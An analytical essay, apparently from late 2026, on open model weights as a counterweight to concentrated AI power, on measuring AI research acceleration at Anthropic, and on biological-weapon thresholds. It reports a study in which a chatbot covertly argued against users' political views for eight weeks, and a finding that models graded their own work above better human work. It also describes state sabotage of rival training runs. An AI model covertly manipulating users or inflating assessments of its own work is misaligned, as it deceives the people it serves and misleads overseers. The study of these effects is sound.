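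The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. After two more doublings, Horinger would have about 3% of the largest data centre's capacity.

Chips are also becoming more concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that five large American technology companies raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Several of them rent chips to anyone who pays, so a business with an open model can choose between suppliers instead of relying on the owner of a closed model. This gives the business some independence, but nothing close to the suppliers' own computing capacity.

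People in the field saw the problem early. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in an email quoted by Willison (2024) that open-sourcing everything could help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness could either strengthen or weaken the established powers, depending on whether hardware or software was the bottleneck.

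### Keeping a lead or spreading the technology

The United States has focused its chip policy on its lead over competitors. It used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, an approach that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale". In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected this approach for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

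Sullivan was talking about chips, but the two approaches would lead to very different rules for releasing model weights. Under a sliding scale, a developer might publish each model once it had a successor two generations newer. If each generation doubled capability, open models would stay a factor of 4 behind, however quickly new generations came. With a delay fixed in months, the gap would depend on the pace of progress. If developers published every model after a year, open models would be a factor of 4 behind when capability doubled every six months and a factor of 16 behind when it doubled every three. Under a rule to keep the largest possible lead, developers would never publish a model that could help a rival catch up, even if it was useless to terrorists.

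Supporters of chip controls still use Sullivan's reasoning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. It expects this would help Chinese developers close the gap with the best American models. The warning is plausible, given that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

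The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to who is first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, makes a country powerful when businesses throughout its economy adopt it, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through many more industries and became the stronger economy. Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which was better at putting computers to use. Ding attributes much of the difference to education, because widespread adoption takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

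If Ding is right, a six-month lead at the frontier is worth little, because most firms need far longer to reorganise their work around any model. Open weights then look like a better counterweight. A country whose best model is a year old could still do better than the leader by using it more widely. Publishing the weights might even benefit the publisher's own country, if its firms adopt the model faster than foreign firms do.

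But Ding's cases concern economic strength over decades, and Sullivan's rule makes more sense for advantages that take effect at once. A state that can break into every rival's military network this month doesn't have to wait for its factories to adopt anything. Ding's argument also weakens if the frontier moves much faster than society can adapt. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one participant argues that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of technology happen at human speed, so if a leader's progress became 100 times as fast, its rivals wouldn't learn from it 100 times as fast. Publishing weights is an exception, since a rival can download a model the day it appears, but the rival's firms still have to learn to use it.

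### Sabotage as a counterweight

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country's rivals would let it build a decisive lead. They distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly could also neutralise those weapons, perhaps by finding every missile submarine. One route to such a monopoly is automated AI research, which at a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

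A state that saw a rival approaching this point would have reason to act first, whether it expected the rival to control its AI or to lose control of it. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling of the rival's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think the leading powers are already in this standoff, and that no state will openly try to dominate the others if it expects them to disable its project.

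Hendrycks and colleagues would apply a relative standard to states and an absolute one to terrorists. A state provokes sabotage by trying to get too far ahead. Terrorists must not obtain a dangerous model at all, so the strategy includes keeping the weights of the most advanced models secure. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore accept the misuse threshold and rely on sabotage to prevent a monopoly. Relying on sabotage might work for the United States and China, but a small country or a company's customers couldn't credibly threaten anyone's data centres.

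Deterrence could still help them indirectly. If it slowed the frontier so that capability doubled every year instead of every six months, a six-month lag would mean a capability gap of about 1.4 times instead of 2. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but considers a permanent stop to AI progress implausible. It also warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build their data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

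Knowing when to act may be harder. Satellites can spot a new data centre but not a better algorithm that halves a rival's doubling time. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage and inspections to detect such advances. A state with poor intelligence might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

### Evidence that would favour each side

One test of whether power depends on a relative lead is what happens when an open model catches up with a closed one. If the lead matters more, the closed model's owner should soon lose customers, pricing power or political influence, even though its own model works as well as before. Lohn's testimony that cheap Chinese models reduce American leverage is some evidence of this. If absolute capability matters more, we would expect organisations that run older open models to keep their independence as the frontier advances, and governments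 that replace officials with AI to gain about as much control over citizens whether or not their rivals have the same model.

The importance of chips is easier to test, because many organisations already run the same open models on very different amounts of hardware. If their useful output rises nearly in proportion to their chips, the 7% figure weakens the counterweight argument. The figure matters much less if most organisations run out of valuable work for the model long before they run out of chips.

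Ding's thesis would gain support if countries that used older models widely saw faster productivity growth than countries that had the best models but adopted them slowly. Sullivan's would gain support if a lead of a few months let a country gain an advantage its rivals couldn't later reverse, such as lasting access to their military networks. Waiting for the second kind of evidence before choosing a policy would be unwise, because it would appear only after a country had gained such an advantage.

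Observers should also compare the lag of open models with the pace of the frontier. If the lag stays at six months while frontier progress doubles in speed, the gap in capability grows. If the lag falls to three months, the followers are speeding up too, and a leader will find it much harder to turn faster research into dominance.

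## Measuring economic and strategic advantage before release

A release threshold based on power would need a test that a developer can run before publishing a model's weights. For biological weapons, a laboratory can run a trial with a harmless microbe, and the result doesn't depend on who owns the model or what the owner's rivals are doing.

Economic advantage depends on how soon a company can put a model to use and how soon its rivals do the same. Suppose a test shows that a model can settle a routine insurance claim for $10, compared with $40 for a clerk. An insurer with a million claims a year could save $30 million a year, but only after it has moved its records off paper and connected the model to its payment system. If its rivals install the same model on the same day, competition will probably turn most of the saving into lower premiums, and the insurer will gain no lead. If they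 take two years longer, the insurer could be $60 million ahead, even though the test result is the same in both cases.

Weapons tests are also incomplete, since they can't predict whether anyone will attempt an attack. But a single attacker can do the damage, so it makes sense to restrict a model because of what it can do. Economic or strategic advantage requires a whole organisation, money and time during which competitors fail to respond. A power threshold would therefore have to be based on a capability that makes advantage possible, because tests can't measure the advantage itself.

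AI research is the easiest capability to measure because the developer is also the first user. Its staff can work with a new model for weeks or months before release, and the company can see whether its progress speeds up. An insurer's first year of using the model, by contrast, comes after release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Early measurements were poor. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument rested largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also used internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, none of which was public.

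METR reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do their job, up to 17% of the staff could still think it can, at the usual 95% confidence level (18% if only 15 answer). Those employees might be the ones who have worked out how to use the model.

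METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. This seems the more important criticism, because a model that can't replace a single researcher might still help all of them work much faster. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

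### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next attempt was far more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, whose combined hours came to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data also included training metrics and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

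METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. It combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model, much as Ho and colleagues' formula does. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting the scores against time, fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to those after it, and comparing the slopes. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

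| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore miss an acceleration while it is happening.

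METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. One can get this number by treating the causes as factors that multiply to a twofold speedup. AI then contributes a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes about 1.15.

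METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, a company could speed up considerably, and perhaps gain a large lead, before AI could replace its researchers.

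### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't describe estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks, among other things. The forecasters around Lifland nonetheless moved their predicted dates much earlier after the report. They all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

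Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could speed up other developers. Any public test of research ability would have this problem, because good evidence that a company has found a faster way to improve its models may reveal the method. A biology laboratory, by contrast, can report that a model helped novices without publishing the protocol. Outside evaluators can review evidence about a company's research methods in confidence, but then everyone else has to trust them.

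METR is fairly well placed to earn this trust. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But it depends on those companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose that access if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A release rule would need an evaluator that the company couldn't restrict in this way.

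### How a doubling compares with the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, so METR's estimate falls almost exactly on it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. In its stock-market filing, as Cotra quotes it, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

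Cotra also calculates that researchers must improve algorithms three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. In the earlier example, doubling the pace turned a 9-fold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still contributes a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27 instead of 3, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic improvement in one year.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling that rate on the same chips would then require labour to be 9 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times for the required speed-up, rising to about 10 times once the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

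METR's *Notes* cite Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that it is 2 times as fast in overall progress, 8 times as fast in merged code, or 12 times as fast in its employees' impressions, but only overall progress counts towards its threshold.

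METR separately reviewed the August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version of Anthropic's report in which the company was less certain than in the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

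METR's figure of 1.97 for that period is too close to 2 for the difference to be meaningful. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has an interval that extends up to 2.8, about 1.5 times the estimate. If this uncertainty were typical, a company that wanted to be confident of staying below 2 would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.4. Developers already leave buffers below their weapons thresholds, and they need a large one for this threshold.

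### Why the tests are wearing out

Anthropic kept its August rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished a good model from a better one.

The S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues shows why improvements are hard to detect when scores are already high. With the slope *α* set to 1, one unit of extra capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%. A model already four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and another unit adds only 1.1 points. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, nobody will notice that gain. METR (2026) gives a stricter example, in which a tester wants to find the longest tasks a model can do while failing at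 most 1% of the time. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model ever reaches 99%, so the measured length is zero for every model.

The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. On the original tasks, it had been doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. For example, it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results.

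METR's employees found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because experts have to mark each answer and may disagree about what a good one looks like.

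These judgement-heavy tasks probably matter more to power than the easily checked ones. A company gains little from a model that runs experiments quickly if people still have to decide which experiments to run. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

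Even a very long time horizon wouldn't show that a model could run a project. METR points out that its original tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people. A model might complete a three-year programming task alone and still be poor at finding out what a client wants or persuading another department to share its data.

### Office work

The most direct way to measure how well models do cognitive labour outside AI research is to give them real work and check whether an employer would accept the results. Epoch AI did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), using tasks from its own work. None of the six recent models tested met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

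Epoch graded the work by hand against its standard for staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so a threshold based on the index would not have distinguished them. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has similarly found that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, easily checked tasks.

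Programming benchmarks can also overstate how well an AI does the job. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. A threshold based on such a benchmark would probably be triggered too early.

A model can be economically valuable long before its work meets an employer's standard. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report but only four to correct a model's flawed draft. The draft fails Epoch's test but still saves six hours. A company's gain depends on how quickly its staff can find the mistakes, which varies with the staff and the kind of work as well as the model. Epoch's test is better at showing when a model could replace people than when it starts to give an employer an advantage.

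Epoch's test would be slow to repeat because experts have to do the grading. When the models graded, they rated their own output above better human work. Epoch is also a research group, so a model that failed its test might already be good enough for work at a bank or a tax office. A threshold for cognitive labour would need tasks from many occupations, graded by people from each one.

### Persuasion

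Persuasion looks easier to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a model or not, then compare the two groups' opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran such experiments for *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A developer could set a threshold at this level and test a model against it before release.

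The result depends heavily on how people use the model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

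Covert persuasion could still be harmful despite its small effect on each person, because it doesn't need anyone's consent and so can reach more people. In an invented example, 2% of adults agree to an open conversation about a policy, while 60% use a chatbot whose owner has told it to argue covertly. If the effects in the experiment carried over, the open conversations would shift average opinion in the country by 0.42 points (21 × 0.02) and the covert ones by 0.6 points (1 × 0.6).

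The users of a popular chatbot give its company influence that no test of the model would detect. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model's skill at arguing but would have to find their own audience. So a persuasion threshold might keep a model away from small campaign groups without reducing the company's much larger influence. It could still be worthwhile for preventing fraud, which depends more on persuasive skill than on having an audience.

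### Pretraining loss

Some researchers would rather use an easily measured number that tracks general capability than test each ability separately. The leading candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model reads a passage and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

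In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported its models' loss on its own code over time. METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

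Pachocki wanted to keep AI under control, not to prevent anyone from becoming too powerful, but a developer could in principle use the same number to decide whether to publish a model's weights. The number is available as soon as the first stage of training ends, and the developer doesn't need volunteers or experts to mark anything.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for several OpenAI models:

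| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and comes third. Anthropic's own models show the same thing: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would have missed most of these gains.

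Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Another problem is that the companies measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. An outside body could fix this last problem, but not the other two, by measuring every model on a secret set of text.

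Loss can still indicate capabilities that ordinary tests miss, which matters more for an open release than for a hosted model. A model with a very low loss might look harmless in those tests because nobody has yet trained it to use what it has learned. Anyone who downloads it and has enough computing power can add the reinforcement learning that the developer left out.

### Anthropic's September measurements

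In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring the company instead of the model. The measurements cover how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic gave its own current figures and promised to let several outside organisations check such figures from inside the company.

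The share of research that AI does is the closest of these to a measure of growing advantage. But AI can do a large share of the work without producing a large speed-up. If AI took over 90% of the tasks and the other 10% had originally taken half the time, the company could at most double its speed. Oversight of agents is mainly about whether the AI stays under control, and a company with excellent oversight could still be dangerously powerful.

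The allocation of computing power is a useful measure because it shows whether a company is using its chips to serve customers or to improve its own models. A company that suddenly stopped renting out most of its chips might be preparing to keep its best model for its own use. But outsiders need to verify the figure, and METR couldn't because Anthropic dropped the check that covered it.

### Which measure could decide a release

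The pace of research is the best-studied measure, but it would make a poor release threshold because it describes a company rather than a model. A start-up could train a model as good as Anthropic's and see little acceleration because it has too few chips for experiments. The rule would then let the start-up publish its model but keep Anthropic's equivalent private. The measure would also detect acceleration too late. METR's estimate needed about a year of scores after October 2025, and open models are only about four to six months behind the frontier. They could have matched the first models built at the faster pace before anyone was confident that research had accelerated.

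The best basis for a threshold seems to be real tasks in AI research and office work, with experts grading the model's results against those of competent people. Testers can run these tasks on one model before release, without knowing what rivals have. They can also fine-tune the model first, as someone who downloaded it would. A developer might agree not to publish a model's weights if the model meets a professional standard on most of the tasks for less than a person's salary. An outside body would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them as models approach the maximum score.

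A threshold that measures replacement of human labour would be reached too late for advantages that start with partial help, and it would also apply to models that many ordinary businesses want. The developer could use pretraining loss as an early warning to decide when to start the expensive tests. These tests could include persuasion trials, with the pass mark based on open conversation because models show the largest effect there.

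None of this would show whether the developer itself was becoming too powerful. A regulator would need the power to demand the kind of company data that METR saw at Anthropic, including data on how unreleased models are used and how chips are allocated. It would need this data whether or not the company ever released a model.

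## Which line was crossed first

Models crossed the biological line first, according to the developers' published dates. Anthropic put stricter biological safeguards on a model in May 2025, and OpenAI first rated a model High for AI self-improvement in November 2026. That order supports the concern that misuse thresholds lead developers to withdraw open models too early. But the biological date is uncertain, because Anthropic and OpenAI acted when they could no longer rule out the danger. The self-improvement rating is only an early sign of decisive advantage, which nobody seems to have yet.

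### The dated record

Biology has two lines, one for giving novices significant help with known weapons and one for giving expert-level help with novel ones. These lines correspond roughly to Anthropic's two weapons thresholds and OpenAI's High and Critical levels. The table leaves out cyberattacks.

| Date | Model | Line | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution |
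| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Known weapons | High, as a precaution |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | Known weapons | High, as a precaution |
| April 7, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Known weapons | Hard to be confident either way; safeguards applied |
| | | Novel weapons | Below the line |
| | | AI research | Below the line, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Known weapons | High, as a precaution |
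| | | Novel weapons | Below Critical |
| | | AI research | Below High |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Known weapons | High |
| | | AI research | High |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel weapons | Below the line |

The first date comes from Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Fortune noted at the time that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer on a customer's behalf, was the first OpenAI product rated High in biology. The last OpenAI entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), Astra was rated High for self-improvement, while a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below that level.

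### Crossings declared on doubt

Anthropic's policy in 2025 made an early crossing likely because it required stricter safeguards both for models that reached a threshold and for models that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic could show this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and that it might remove them if the model did not.

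OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a similar reason. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. OpenAI repeated this almost word for word for GPT-5.

Another year of progress did not clear up the doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed three of four tests for the known-weapons line, but one pass depends on how OpenAI counted refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the expert mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model might know, which matters for open weights because anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals. But it shows only that the model might be past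 the line. OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports similar uncertainty about known weapons. It says the model gives specific, actionable information and may save even experts substantial time, but that it is hard to be confident the model has crossed the line.

The evidence on novel weapons is clearer. Anthropic asked people with biology doctorates to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts in the field could consistently produce largely feasible ones. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design on GPT-6 Astra, and the model fell short of the preliminary mark on all of them. On some, it scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, it scored 0.528,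 compared with 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a mark of 0.6. On predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses could enter, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.45, against a mark of 0.75. The same model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, which is some evidence against the view that one general capability raises all the others together.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the novel-weapons line. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

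Anthropic has also changed the wording of its novel-weapons threshold. In April 2026, it conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to teams working on novel weapons, because they made people more productive in general. The company didn't count this as crossing the threshold, and later rewrote it to cover only models that substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. A literal reading of the old wording would mean the threshold was crossed no later than April 2026.

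### What 153 novices could do

The best public check on the known-weapons line is a study run in the same summer as OpenAI's first High rating. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. These models included Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 from August 7, both of which had prompted the precautions.

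The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues set goals but gave no instructions, and the volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

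The main measure was completing the three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. AI made no significant difference to any single task either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed, and more of them succeeded than people without AI at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored.

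So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The volunteers' behaviour suggests why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

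This suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI drew the line early, at least if "significant help" means making a novice much more likely to succeed in a laboratory. A 1.4-fold increase would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a weapon to 1.4 in a thousand.

They may still have drawn the line in the right place. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, the volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved a great deal since. The result is also less reassuring about a model whose weights are public, because people could keep adding better tools to it for years.

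The same generation of models appeared much more helpful for problems that could be solved at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems of this kind, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. The study was smaller than the laboratory trial, with 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written tasks.

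These results are compatible, because a model can tell a novice what has probably gone wrong with an experiment long before the novice can fix it by hand. Developers mostly test models with questions, which are more like Zhang and colleagues' tasks than laboratory work. A model will therefore tend to reach the known-weapons line in these tests before it makes much difference in a laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the models of late 2026, so we don't know when a model first gave novices substantial practical help, or whether one has.

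### The economy so far

Nobody has run a trial to test whether models confer a decisive advantage, so the evidence on *P* is indirect. If models already gave the companies that use them a large lead, some of that lead should appear in their productivity and profits.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. But this is the effect of spending money on AI, and for a while it would be the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

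Company surveys support this. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. AI use is widespread in some industries, but most businesses have yet to learn how much the models are worth to them.

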